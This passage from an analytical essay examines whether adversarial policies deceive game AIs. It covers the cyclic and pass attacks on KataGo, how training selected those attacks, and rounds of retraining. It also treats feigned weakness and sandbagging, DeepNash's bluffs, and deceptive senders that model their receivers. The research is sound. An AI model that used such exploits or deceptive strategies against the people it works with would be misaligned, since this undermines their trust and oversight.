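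The timing affects the count in bits too. Suppose KataGo gives itself a 1 percent chance of losing both just before move 189 and just after it. Skyrms's measure then gives $\log_2(0.01/0.01) = 0$, because KataGo's estimate hasn't changed, even though the truth has. Carson would count causing someone to persist in a false belief as deception, but to tell whether the attacker caused KataGo's false estimate to persist, we need to know what KataGo would have estimated without the ring.

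### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues made this comparison using pairs of nearly identical positions. One pair comes from a game between a member of the team and KataGo. In the first position, KataGo has a ring-shaped group that cannot be saved. In the second, one stone has changed colour, which breaks the ring but still doesn't save the group. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect who is winning, which groups live or die, how many liberties they have, or what the best next moves are. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, used without search, evaluate the two positions very differently.

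The paper gives no percentages for these pairs, so we can't convert the difference to bits. But David Wu, KataGo's developer, confirms its direction in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, another LessWrong post. Across many positions from the attack, Wu found that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the stones inside still have no way out.

The comparison also has a control, in which the ring was already broken and swapping a stone made no unusual difference inside the network. When the swap completed or broke a ring, two sets of activations in one layer stood out across the whole board. They stood out less in a pair where KataGo's high estimate was correct because the ring was in no danger.

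Wu suspects that the network miscounts liberties. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works if the group has ends. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started and the network adds the same liberties again, so it might count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one normal game in a thousand, which is too rare for the network to learn a more complicated method from self-play.

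Tseng and colleagues have since cast doubt on the part about convolution. They trained a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, an architecture that doesn't restrict information to neighbouring points, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that only plays its equal may settle on a way of judging groups that its games give it no reason to change.

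On either explanation, KataGo treats a group as safe when the opponent can capture it. Nobody has identified a specific error like this in the runner. The attacker also helps produce KataGo's error, because it consistently leads KataGo into building large rings, which are rare in normal games. The shopkeeper, by contrast, merely profits from a belief about the rain that the customer already holds. KataGo sometimes also misjudges a ring with one stone missing, so the loop may not need to be complete.

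### Is a win estimate a belief?

A win estimate resembles a belief in that it can be true or false, changes with the position, and guides KataGo's moves when KataGo searches. If the search rates the ring as safe, defending it doesn't raise the estimate, so KataGo plays elsewhere. The programs that Pelrine beat by hand resigned once their estimates fell sharply. By the relaxed, predictive standard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, KataGo believes that it is winning.

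The evaluation is unlike a belief in other ways. The network computes it afresh for each position, and we would hesitate to say what a person believed if their estimate went from 91 percent to under 1 percent and then to over 99 percent within six moves. KataGo can also escape danger without any sign of recognising it. In six of ten games that the attacker lost, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but its moves were mostly consistent with routine ways of finishing a won game.

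This objection matters only for definitions of deception that require a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte require only a misinformative state, and a wrong estimate is one. Someone who thinks that only creatures with minds have beliefs will conclude that nobody can deceive KataGo, but that conclusion would apply to any attack, including one that fed KataGo lies.

### A prediction about a different game

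One could object that the value head, which learned from self-play, was estimating KataGo's chance of winning against a copy of itself, not against the attacker. Its 99 percent may have been correct for that game, because a copy of KataGo playing the attacker's side might not notice that it could capture the ring.

An evaluation can predict the results of self-play correctly and still be wrong about the position. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can force a win with a simple strategy, but when KataGo plays both sides from there, Black loses 40 percent of the time. A 60 percent estimate of Black's chance of winning would predict self-play perfectly, but the correct value under best play is 100 percent.

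The objection fails for the pass attack. KataGo's training games used hundreds of visits per move, and a copy of KataGo with that much search would find that it could win immediately by passing. For the cyclic attack, the best evidence comes from KataGo's later training. Wu began to start a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions with rings, and within two months the network's estimates had changed dramatically for many of those positions. So copies of KataGo that played on from them must often have got results the old estimates didn't predict. This evidence is imperfect because the copies were also learning to handle rings as they played.

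KataGo nearly always loses to the cyclic attacker, so if we judge its estimate against the actual game, even 50 percent is far too high before the attacker has placed a stone. The attacker's moves can't have caused that error. If we judge the estimate against the position instead, it becomes false at a particular move, after the attacker has helped to create the ring.

| "KataGo will win", as a prediction about | Before KataGo's decisive mistake | After it |
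|---|---|---|
| Best play by both sides | True | False |
| KataGo with search against itself | True in the pass attack, uncertain in the cyclic attack | False in the pass attack, probably often false in the cyclic attack |
| The actual game | False | False |

### The dispute over the scoring rule

When the pass attack first appeared, many Go players protested that KataGo had really won the games. Under the rules people use, both players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would have been far ahead. By those rules, its estimate that it was winning was true, and it lost only because the games were scored differently.

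*Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, records this dispute, including some retractions. One Go player suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules than the ones used to score the games. Its training rules did differ slightly from pure Tromp-Taylor. They removed stray enemy stones from a player's territory, but only if the stones around that territory were "pass-alive", meaning that the opponent couldn't capture them even with unlimited moves in a row. The player withdrew the objection after looking up this definition. KataGo's stones in the published example were not pass-alive, so it would have lost under its training rules too.

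Wang and colleagues scored their games with the same modification. They add that KataGo's network receives the current rules as an input, and that they had turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. According to KataGo's developer, these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20 percent counting rule sets whose differences shouldn't matter here. So KataGo's estimate was false under the rules it was given.

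The critics still have a point about why KataGo went wrong. One participant in the discussion argued that positions where stray stones matter were probably too rare in training for the network to learn the exception. They compared KataGo to a tired driver on a road strewn with realistic dummies of children and a few real children. The driver has learned to treat them all as dummies and sooner or later hits a child. The comparison was meant to excuse KataGo, but it also makes the pass attack look more like deception, because the stray stones resemble stones that KataGo can safely ignore, much as a predator's flash resembles a mate's.

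The error is shallow. With even a little search, KataGo evaluates the outcome if both players pass and finds that it loses. The pass attacker won 88 percent of games against KataGo at 8 visits when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 8 percent at 16 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

Tseng and colleagues later found an attack that depends on another rule that seldom matters. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This attacker won 91 percent of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023, at 512 visits. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

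The cyclic attack doesn't raise this problem, because the attacker removes the ring by ordinary capture, which counts under every set of rules.

### Deception with every stone in view

Sobel's result about games of perfect information leaves one case in which a player who sees everything might be deceived, which is when the player fails to work out what the visible position implies. KataGo fits this case, because the ring, the stones around it and every liberty are visible to it, yet it fails to work out that the attacker can capture the ring.

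More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. They say that how well the attack is "hidden" from the search depends on how many moves separate the decisive mistake from the capture. The attack hides a consequence of the position, and only from a player that evaluates positions as KataGo does.

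In a chess trap known as Légal's mate, White moves the knight that stands between Black's bishop and White's queen. Black can now take the queen, but White then checkmates two moves later. Every piece is in plain view, yet a Black player who takes the queen falsely believes that it is safe to take, and most people would say that White had tricked them. In the usual version, White's move is good even if Black sees the trap, so White might have played it anyway.

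A trick play in Go is a clearer case. It gains if the opponent gives the natural answer and loses ground if they find the correct one. A player who knows the correct answer would make this move only in the hope that the opponent doesn't know that answer.

In a trick play, the move itself encourages the opponent to misjudge the position. The one-stone comparison suggests that the ring in the cyclic attack does this to KataGo. The attack also resembles a trick play because the attacker gives away most of the board and can win only if its opponent misjudges the ring. But a strategy can depend on an opponent's mistake without being a trick, as playing paper every time does against someone who plays too much rock.

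The fact that KataGo's weakness existed before the attacker did doesn't rule out deception, because a chess trap also relies on a tendency that the victim already has, such as taking a queen that looks free. But an opponent can also exploit an existing weakness without deceiving anyone. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says that before a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, they would study his games with a computer and play any refutation it found of an opening he liked. Carlsen would then be wrong about his opening, but he would have chosen it unprompted, and his opponent would only be exploiting the mistake. KataGo's case is similar in that it brings its tendency to misjudge rings to every game, but it differs in that KataGo seldom builds a large, vulnerable ring unless an opponent leads it into one.

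## Checking whether training selected the attack for misleading

The cyclic attacker leads KataGo into building rings, which KataGo then misjudges. But the attacker's designers rewarded it for winning, not for causing misjudgements. Training may have kept its moves because they mislead KataGo, or for some other reason, with the false evaluation as a by-product. This difference matters most for Artiga and Paternotte's definition, which requires deceptive behaviour to have the function of misinforming.

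The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts balls by size through a series of sieves. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, not their colour. Similarly, training could have selected an attack that makes KataGo falsely confident without selecting it for that effect.

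### Gradient updates in place of natural selection

A trait's etiological function is the effect that explains why it persists, and training can supply that explanation as well as natural selection can. The attacker's network has a policy head and a value head, as KataGo's does. At each of the attacker's turns in a training game, a search compares the available moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

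$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of the search that went to move *a* in position *s*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the policy head's probability for that move, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update makes moves that the search favours more probable, and the search favours them because the value head associates them with winning.

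Training changes a single network, whereas natural selection acts on a population of rivals that reproduce. This difference doesn't seem to matter, because Artiga and Paternotte accept that a designer's intention can give a screwdriver its function without a population. On their approach, a kind of move has the function of misleading if it tended to mislead the victim during training and became more probable because misleading led to wins.

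Training can produce effects that it didn't select for. The pass attacker's average winning margin kept growing after it was already winning nearly every game, although its designers weren't trying to increase the margin. A victim can also make mistakes against an opponent that was never trained. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple attacker that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win. It won every game against an older KataGo network playing without search, but none once they stopped that network from passing early. The random stones led the network to pass, but no training had selected them for that effect.

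### Barring the early pass

To find out whether the trained pass attacker also depends on early passes, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's program so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, where the surrounding stones are safe from capture. The defended version was only slightly weaker, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither used search. The pass attacker lost every game against the defended version, 1,000 in one test and 1,600 in another.

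The attacker therefore needs KataGo to pass. Training presumably kept the attacker's behaviour because it led KataGo to pass, which is the kind of selection Birch's definition requires. Artiga and Paternotte set a further condition, and the test doesn't settle whether it holds. The defence removes passes after KataGo's search and doesn't change the value head, so KataGo could be just as wrong about who is winning and still win.

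The defence also created a new weakness. In Go, a seki is a stand-off in which whoever plays first loses their stones, so both players should leave it alone. The defended KataGo often can't pass, so it has to play into the seki. In one position, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version gives up its stones and loses by 25.5. An attacker trained against the defended version learned to set up these stand-offs consistently, but it lost to ordinary KataGo.

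KataGo doesn't have to be wrong about anything to lose this way, because its own program forces the losing move. So the same reward and training method can produce an attack that wins without misleading its victim. To find a particular attack's function, we have to look at how it developed.

### From scattered captures to rings

The cyclic attacker trained for 545 million steps against increasingly strong victims, all with the pass defence. A Go expert on the team examined its games after roughly every tenth of the training. Early on, it beat a weak KataGo network by capturing stones without a consistent plan. By about 220 million steps, it was luring stronger networks into building large groups with few liberties. It surrounded these groups with kos and with single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often then filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups,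 and lost both. The target group was usually not a ring at this stage, but from about 270 million steps it usually was.

In every game the expert examined, the attacker won through a capture that the victim had misjudged. The misjudgement remained even when the type of capture changed, but this is not enough to show that training selected for it. An attacker this weak could hardly win a major capture from a strong program any other way, so we would expect to find misjudgements even if they were by-products.

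The weak early network is a more useful comparison. As the attacker turned to large groups, its win rate against this network fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save its group even though it hadn't learned to see the trap. If so, a false evaluation helps the attacker only when it leads the victim to leave a group undefended.

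Some of KataGo's false confidence is certainly a by-product. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the home page of the project's website, reports that KataGo remains confident "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost," when its confidence can no longer affect the result. But KataGo also makes an earlier error, when it could still defend the ring. Its search rates the position that would result from playing elsewhere as won when it is lost. This false evaluation helps to explain the fatal move, so it is the one that training could have selected for.

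That explanation works only for a victim that searches. The first victims in the attacker's training didn't search, so their value estimates didn't influence their moves. Rings may therefore have spread at first because of their effect on the policy head, and persisted later because they also misled the search. Such changes of function are common in evolution. Artiga and Paternotte mention feathers, which first regulated body temperature and later served for flight. They care about why a trait has been maintained recently, so the later stages of the attacker's training matter most.

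### Hidden, or only hard to calculate

In those later stages, the victim's search grew from 256 to 131,072 visits per move. If training was selecting for misjudgement, the traps should have become harder for a searching program to detect. Wang and colleagues found that the delay between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture did grow between the two sets of games they compared.

| | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Average moves to capture | Standard deviation |
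|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 games | Earlier version, trained against at most 256 visits | 1,600 | 6.36 | 2.87 |
| 25 games | Final version, trained against up to 131,072 visits | 10 million | 8.36 | 2.69 |

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the true averages were equal (p = 0.0143). But the attacker and the victim's search both changed between the two samples, and both samples contain only games that the attacker won. A victim with more search escapes the shorter traps, so the games it still loses will contain longer traps, even if the attacker hasn't changed.

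The researchers acknowledge this bias but think it can't be substantial, because the attacker won about three quarters of its games at the higher setting. Their own figures suggest otherwise. In six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits, the capture came only three moves after the last chance to win. With more search, KataGo found a winning move in all six of those positions, needing at most 2.5 million visits. Against ten million visits, the attacker would probably have lost those games, and they would have dropped out of the sample. Removing them raises the first average to

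$$\frac{25 \times 6.36 - 6 \times 3}{19} \approx 7.4$$

which accounts for about half the difference. The expert's account of the training games is better evidence that the attacker itself changed. Towards the end of training, it began producing rings with a longer delay before capture, and it started to win consistently against victims with more search. But this is one person's reading of a small sample.

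Even if training did favour longer delays, it might have been selecting for positions that are hard to calculate, without any concealment. A strong player's ten-move combination is hard to calculate too, and we don't usually call it deceptive. One reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the follow-up research, suggests that some of the newer attacks simply delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to notice. The project's own commentary in *Positional adversarial training* gives this some support. It describes an attacker that connects the stones surrounding the ring, which gives them more liberties, so KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger in time.

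Difficulty alone doesn't explain why KataGo errs so confidently. A player who can't calculate a position should be unsure about it, but KataGo rates its win as nearly certain. Difficulty also doesn't explain why even a billion visits didn't lead KataGo to a winning move in the positions the researchers tested. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would prove otherwise. The delay and the misjudgement probably work together, because the search has to rely on the network's false evaluation until it reaches the capture.

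A longer delay would then help by keeping KataGo from detecting an error it has already made. Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers this because it includes keeping information from a victim. The strong player's combination is different if it works even against an opponent who foresees it.

Concealment is easier to identify when a human carries out the attack. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the later ring attacks against a retrained KataGo at 512 visits. In the failed games, KataGo detected the danger in time. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine then tried to distract it by threatening to cut off the ring's tail with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo correctly gave up the tail but then missed its last chance to save the rest. The page suggests that the final threat must not appear to endanger the ring. Pelrine's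 intention to distract KataGo is enough to give the move that function. The trained attacker's moves may resemble Pelrine's, but any such function would have to come from training.

### Retraining the victim

A more direct way to test whether an attack depends on an error is to correct the error. David Wu began retraining KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, starting with 0.08 percent of self-play games. He chose the positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

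The original attacker had won all 1,048 of its games against an earlier network without search. Against a retrained network from May 2023, it won only 118 of 2,000, and none of 400 when that network used search. In another retrained network, Wang and colleagues found that retraining had changed the same two sets of activations that changed when they swapped one stone to break a ring. The attack therefore seems to have depended on KataGo's misjudgement of rings. But retraining also taught KataGo better moves in these positions, and those moves may have been enough to stop the attack.

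The researchers then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, using about half the computing power of its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47 percent over 400 games at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used rings, but in the published example the ring was in the middle of one side instead of a corner. The attacker's win rate against the older KataGo network fell from 97 to 56 percent.

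Tseng and colleagues next tested a network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. Training the ring attacker further raised its win rate against this network from zero to 92 percent, though only to 65 percent at 4,096 visits. Further retraining didn't stop the ring attacker that beat the May 2024 network.

They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves, starting from the original attacker and victim. In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved victim. With a little search, each victim usually beat the attackers it had trained against. The final attacker still won 42 percent of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

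These rounds resemble the contest between a mimic and its victims. If male fireflies become better at telling predators from mates, selection favours predators whose flashes still fool them. Males can't ignore every flash, because they would miss real mates, just as KataGo can't defend every large group, because unnecessary defence loses points. The weak early network seems to have survived the attack partly by defending when it didn't need to. But a mimic and its victims adapt at the same time, while each of these programs trained against a frozen opponent.

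The published tests end in 2024, and KataGo has changed since then. According to KataGo's training website, its first official release to support transformers was in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. The new architecture may not have removed the weakness. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes the researchers' own transformer program as just short of superhuman. That program lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attacker at 65,536 visits. But unlike KataGo's main run, it had no special training on rings, and nobody seems to have published a test of the new KataGo networks.

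### Winning, capturing or misleading

Even a complete training history may not show whether the function of the attacker's moves was to mislead KataGo or to capture its stones. Selection favoured moves that won, and in the games that shaped the attacker, the moves that misled KataGo were largely the same ones that captured its stones. Philosophers face a similar problem with frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving object. A frog's visual system might have the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things, and its evolutionary history fits both descriptions because the flies its ancestors ate were small, dark and moving.

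Part of this objection is harmless, because the attacker's stones could capture the ring by misleading KataGo, just as the predatory firefly gets its meal by misleading males. Capture is a rival explanation for why training selected the moves only if training would have kept them even without KataGo's misjudgement.

The best reply comes from the repeated retraining. All nine attackers in the iterated contest used rings, but the rings differed in size, position, and the shape of the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues report that these inside shapes make little difference to optimal play, and that humans find all of them easy to handle. So against a sound opponent, one kind of ring is about as useless as another. The variations matter because a victim that has learned to handle one kind can still fail against the next. The attackers thus moved to shapes that the current victim still handled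 badly, rather than becoming better at capturing stones in general.

That result alone doesn't quite show that training selected the attack for misleading. A rock-paper-scissors player who switches from paper to scissors when an opponent stops favouring rock is also adapting to the opponent's errors, but misleads nobody. Playing paper doesn't cause the opponent to play rock, whereas the one-stone comparison indicates that the ring itself causes KataGo's false evaluation. Together, the two results make it likely that training kept the rings at least partly because KataGo misjudges them.

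The case is weaker for the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and a repetition rule stops it from recapturing. In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when this is harmless, and keeps making similar offers. Another gift would revive a dead group only after move 263, when the attacker has changed the surrounding position. KataGo makes that gift at move 344. The attacker seems to have made an existing bad habit more harmful, which is exploitation whether or not it also misleads.

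It is still unclear whether training selected rings for KataGo's false evaluation of them or only for the bad moves that go with it. Birch's definition requires only selection for the bad moves, and the evidence for that is strong. To test whether training also selected for the false evaluation, researchers could correct KataGo's value estimates for rings, leave its policy head unchanged, and train a new attacker against it. If the new attacker did not use rings, the false evaluation would have been essential to their success. If it still used them, KataGo's tendency to choose the wrong move would be enough to explain why training favours rings.

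## Attackers that feign weakness

The cyclic attacker, like a pool shark, wins after playing badly, but it is roughly as bad at Go as it looks. It relies on its victim making a mistake that a human novice could avoid. A pool shark plays far better than they let on, so even an opponent who reasons perfectly well can be fooled into losing money.

### What feigning requires

A player who feigns weakness needs real strength to hold back. The opponent has to draw conclusions from the player's behaviour, either about how strong the player is or what they will do next. Finally, the player has to switch to better play, or reveal a better hand, while the opponent is still acting on those conclusions; a pool hustler who never does so only loses games.

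A frozen victim doesn't learn from one game to the next, so an attacker can't lose the first game on purpose to set up a win in the second. It could still deceive the victim by feigning weakness within a single game, but only if the victim learned in training to adjust to how its opponent has been playing.

The terms for these tactics vary. The survey *AI Deception* by Chen and colleagues calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and reserves "bluffing" for exaggerated ability. It mainly covers tests and training, where a system may hide what it can do simply to avoid scrutiny. A hustler must also switch to playing well later, because playing badly earns nothing by itself.

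### An opponent that counts

Ahmadi and colleagues turn the pool shark into a repeated game. In each of *T* rounds, two players choose actions and collect payoffs. The shark can plan the whole sequence in advance. The opponent is "count-based", which means that its choice depends only on how often the shark has taken each action so far, or in the last *m* rounds if its memory is limited. Their main example is a rule called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which plays whatever would have earned the most against the shark's past actions:

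$$b_t = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} u_B(a_i, b)$$

Here $a_i$ is the shark's action in round *i* and $u_B$ is the opponent's payoff. ERM is the best possible rule if the shark's next action is drawn at random from its past actions. Ahmadi and colleagues treat this assumption as the opponent's belief, and the shark deceives the opponent by making that belief false.

They also need a standard of honest play. Announcing every action in advance would be honest but ruinous in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Their honest player instead announces a fixed set of probabilities and sticks to it. The deception bonus is what the best planned sequence earns beyond the best announced mixture:

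$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_A(a_t, b_t) \;-\; T\,u_A(\mathbf{a}^*, b^*)$$

where $u_A$ is the shark's payoff, $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the best mixture to announce and $b^*$ is the opponent's best reply to it.

In one game, the shark chooses between *a* and *b*, and the opponent chooses among *a*, *b* and *c*. Each cell lists the shark's payoff first, and ε is a very small number.

| Shark | Opponent plays *a* | Opponent plays *b* | Opponent plays *c* |
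|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, ε/*T* |
| *b* | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, ε/*T* |

The opponent wins by matching the shark's action, and *c* is a safe choice that yields almost nothing. An honest shark can do no better than play each action half the time, in which case the opponent picks *c* and the shark gets 0. If the shark announced that it would play one action noticeably more often, the opponent would match that action and win.

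Suppose instead that the shark alternates, starting with *b*. The opponent breaks ties by choosing the leftmost column.

| Round | Shark's record so far | Opponent plays | Shark plays | Shark earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | *a* | *b* | 1 |
| 2 | one *b* | *b* | *a* | 1 |
| 3 | one *b*, one *a* | *c* | *b* | 0 |
| 4 | two *b*, one *a* | *b* | *a* | 1 |
| 5 | two *b*, two *a* | *c* | *b* | 0 |

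The last two rows then repeat until the game ends. The shark earns 51 over 100 rounds, and honest play earns nothing, so the deception bonus is at least 51.

It is less clear how much of this bonus comes from a false belief. Before round 4, the record suggests that the shark will play *a* with probability 1/3, but the shark is certain to play it. Relative to an even starting estimate, the record misinforms the opponent by $\log_2(2/3)$, or −0.58 bits. By round 100 the record holds 50 *b*s and 49 *a*s, and the figure is only −0.015 bits. The shark still wins a full unit, because ERM responds to whichever move is more frequent in the record, however small the difference. An opponent who tracked the order of play would notice the alternation within a few rounds. Most of the bonus therefore comes from a fault in the learner, although the paper's definition counts all of it as deception.

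Another of their games looks more like hustling, because the shark has to give something up. Action *a* earns the shark nothing. Action *b* earns 1 if the opponent plays *a*, and a large amount, say 10, if the opponent plays *b*. The opponent does best to play *b* against *a* and *a* against *b*. A shark who always plays *b* earns 1 per round. A shark who alternates between the two actions earns nothing when it plays *a*, but this leads the opponent to play *b* in the next round, when the shark plays *b* and earns 10. Its average is therefore 5 per round.

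Ahmadi and colleagues use this game to show that a shark has to plan ahead. The game also shows that a sacrifice doesn't have to be deceptive. If the shark announced that it would play *a* slightly more than half the time, the opponent's best reply would be to play *b* every round, and the shark would average just under 5. The deception bonus is therefore close to zero, though the honest shark sacrifices as often as the alternating one.

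The shark can't earn a bonus against an opponent whose best action is the same whatever the shark does. The opponent will always play that action, regardless of the record.

### Planning the hustle

A shark who knows the opponent's rule *f* can work out the best sequence exactly when the game has few actions. Since only the counts matter, it can tabulate the highest total payoff *V* for every possible set of counts, building each entry from smaller ones:

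$$V(c_1,\dots,c_k) = \max_{i:\,c_i \ge 1}\big[\,V(\dots,c_i-1,\dots) + u_A\big(a_i, f(\dots,c_i-1,\dots)\big)\big]$$

The table has on the order of $T^k$ entries for *k* actions, which is manageable for two or three actions but not for twenty. If the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds and *m* is small, the shark can tabulate recent sequences instead.

For opponents with longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff, provided that no payoff is negative. They divide the game into blocks of *m* rounds. The best sequence must earn at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. So the attacker alternates, filling the opponent's memory with a misleading record in one block and exploiting it in the next.

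The shark may not need to know the opponent's rule. If it has a list of possible rules, it can try the best sequence of actions against each and learn which sequence gives the highest payoff. This still guarantees roughly half the optimal payoff in a long game, provided there is a "blank" action that gives both players zero and that the shark can repeat to clear the opponent's memory.

Against ERM with unlimited memory, the general problem is much harder. Even in zero-sum games, finding a sequence that earns within any constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. An earlier paper, *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024), proved a weaker hardness result for games that are not zero-sum.

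A hardness result concerns the worst case, so a training run may still find a good hustle in a particular game. Ahmadi and colleagues measured the bonus against ERM in small games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, with 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap, and it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In zero-sum games it also grew with the number of actions.

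### Refusing to be hustled

The opponents in this model predict actions and have no notion of skill, so the shark's "weakness" is only a record of past actions that leads them to expect similar ones. *Hustling in Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Execution* (Archibald and Shoham, 2011) models skill directly. In its games, a player may fail to carry out an intended action, such as a pool shot, and one player's true accuracy is not common knowledge. Hustling means pretending to be less accurate than one is.

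Archibald's thesis *Skill and billiards* (2011) describes a hustle-proof strategy for repeated zero-sum games. The strategy guarantees a player who doesn't know the opponent's skill the same payoff the player could have secured by knowing it.

So a shark can't push a careful opponent below that guarantee. The opponent becomes vulnerable when it tries to earn more than the guarantee by playing in a way that would be right only against someone as weak as the shark appears. The mark in a pool hall makes the same mistake by agreeing to play for money. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite earlier work that identifies learning rules that give a shark no deception bonus.

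### A hidden 10 in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and remove the lower-ranked one. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the low-ranked Spy captures it if the Spy attacks first. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program, DeepNash, to play the game. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and reached third place in its rankings.

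In one of these games, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 towards the opponent's 10, as a Spy would. The opponent, apparently expecting a weak piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. Perolat and colleagues call this negative bluffing, because a strong piece passes for a weak one. In a positive bluff from another game, DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout, which ranks only 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up a Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy.

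DeepNash also gives up material to keep its strength hidden. In one position, its 9 could have captured a 6, but DeepNash gave that move zero probability. The capture would have revealed the 9 to the opponent. In another game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, while the opponent had revealed several of their strongest pieces. DeepNash still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and it won.

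The negative bluff meets every condition for feigned weakness. The 10 was strong, the opponent judged its strength by how it moved, and DeepNash gained when the opponent attacked. But Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally describe the behaviour that way. DeepNash doesn't search ahead or keep an explicit model of what its opponent believes.

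DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play, and its training aimed at equilibrium play rather than at beating one particular opponent, so it isn't an adversarial policy. Its bluffs, such as hiding strong pieces, are part of good Stratego and don't depend on any one opponent's bad habits.

### Posing as a random player

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a deceiver that does model its victim. In the main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

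The receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random, and the other two want to keep at least a certain amount for themselves. After each offer, the receiver updates the probability it gives each kind by Bayes' rule. If it thinks the sender wants money, it turns down low offers to get better ones. If it thinks the offers are random, it accepts them all, since refusing would change nothing.

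A more sophisticated sender can simulate this reasoning and take advantage of it. It opens with a generous offer, which a money-seeking sender would rarely make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, which doesn't arouse suspicion because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The sender ends up with 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected it to keep, depending on which amount it wanted.

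The sender feigns weakness in an unusual way, by pretending to have no plan at all. At first it doesn't use its ability to respond to refusals, and it gives up real gains by making generous offers. It stops pretending when it lowers its offers.

Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game in which the deceiver misrepresents what it knows. Only the row player sees which of two payoff tables has been chosen at random. Each number in the tables is the column player's loss.

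| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays top in table 1, where top averages 2 and bottom averages 2/3. In table 2 it plays bottom for the same reason. A column player who knows this can infer the table from the row and lose nothing. A deceptive row player in table 1 therefore opens with bottom. The column player concludes that it is in table 2, chooses left, and loses 4. Neither player sees the payoffs until all 12 rounds are over, so the column player doesn't correct its mistake. The deceptive player finished 7 points ahead on average, and the largest possible lead is 8.

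A column player that reasons one level deeper works out that the table is really table 1, chooses right, and wins 2 from the deceiver.

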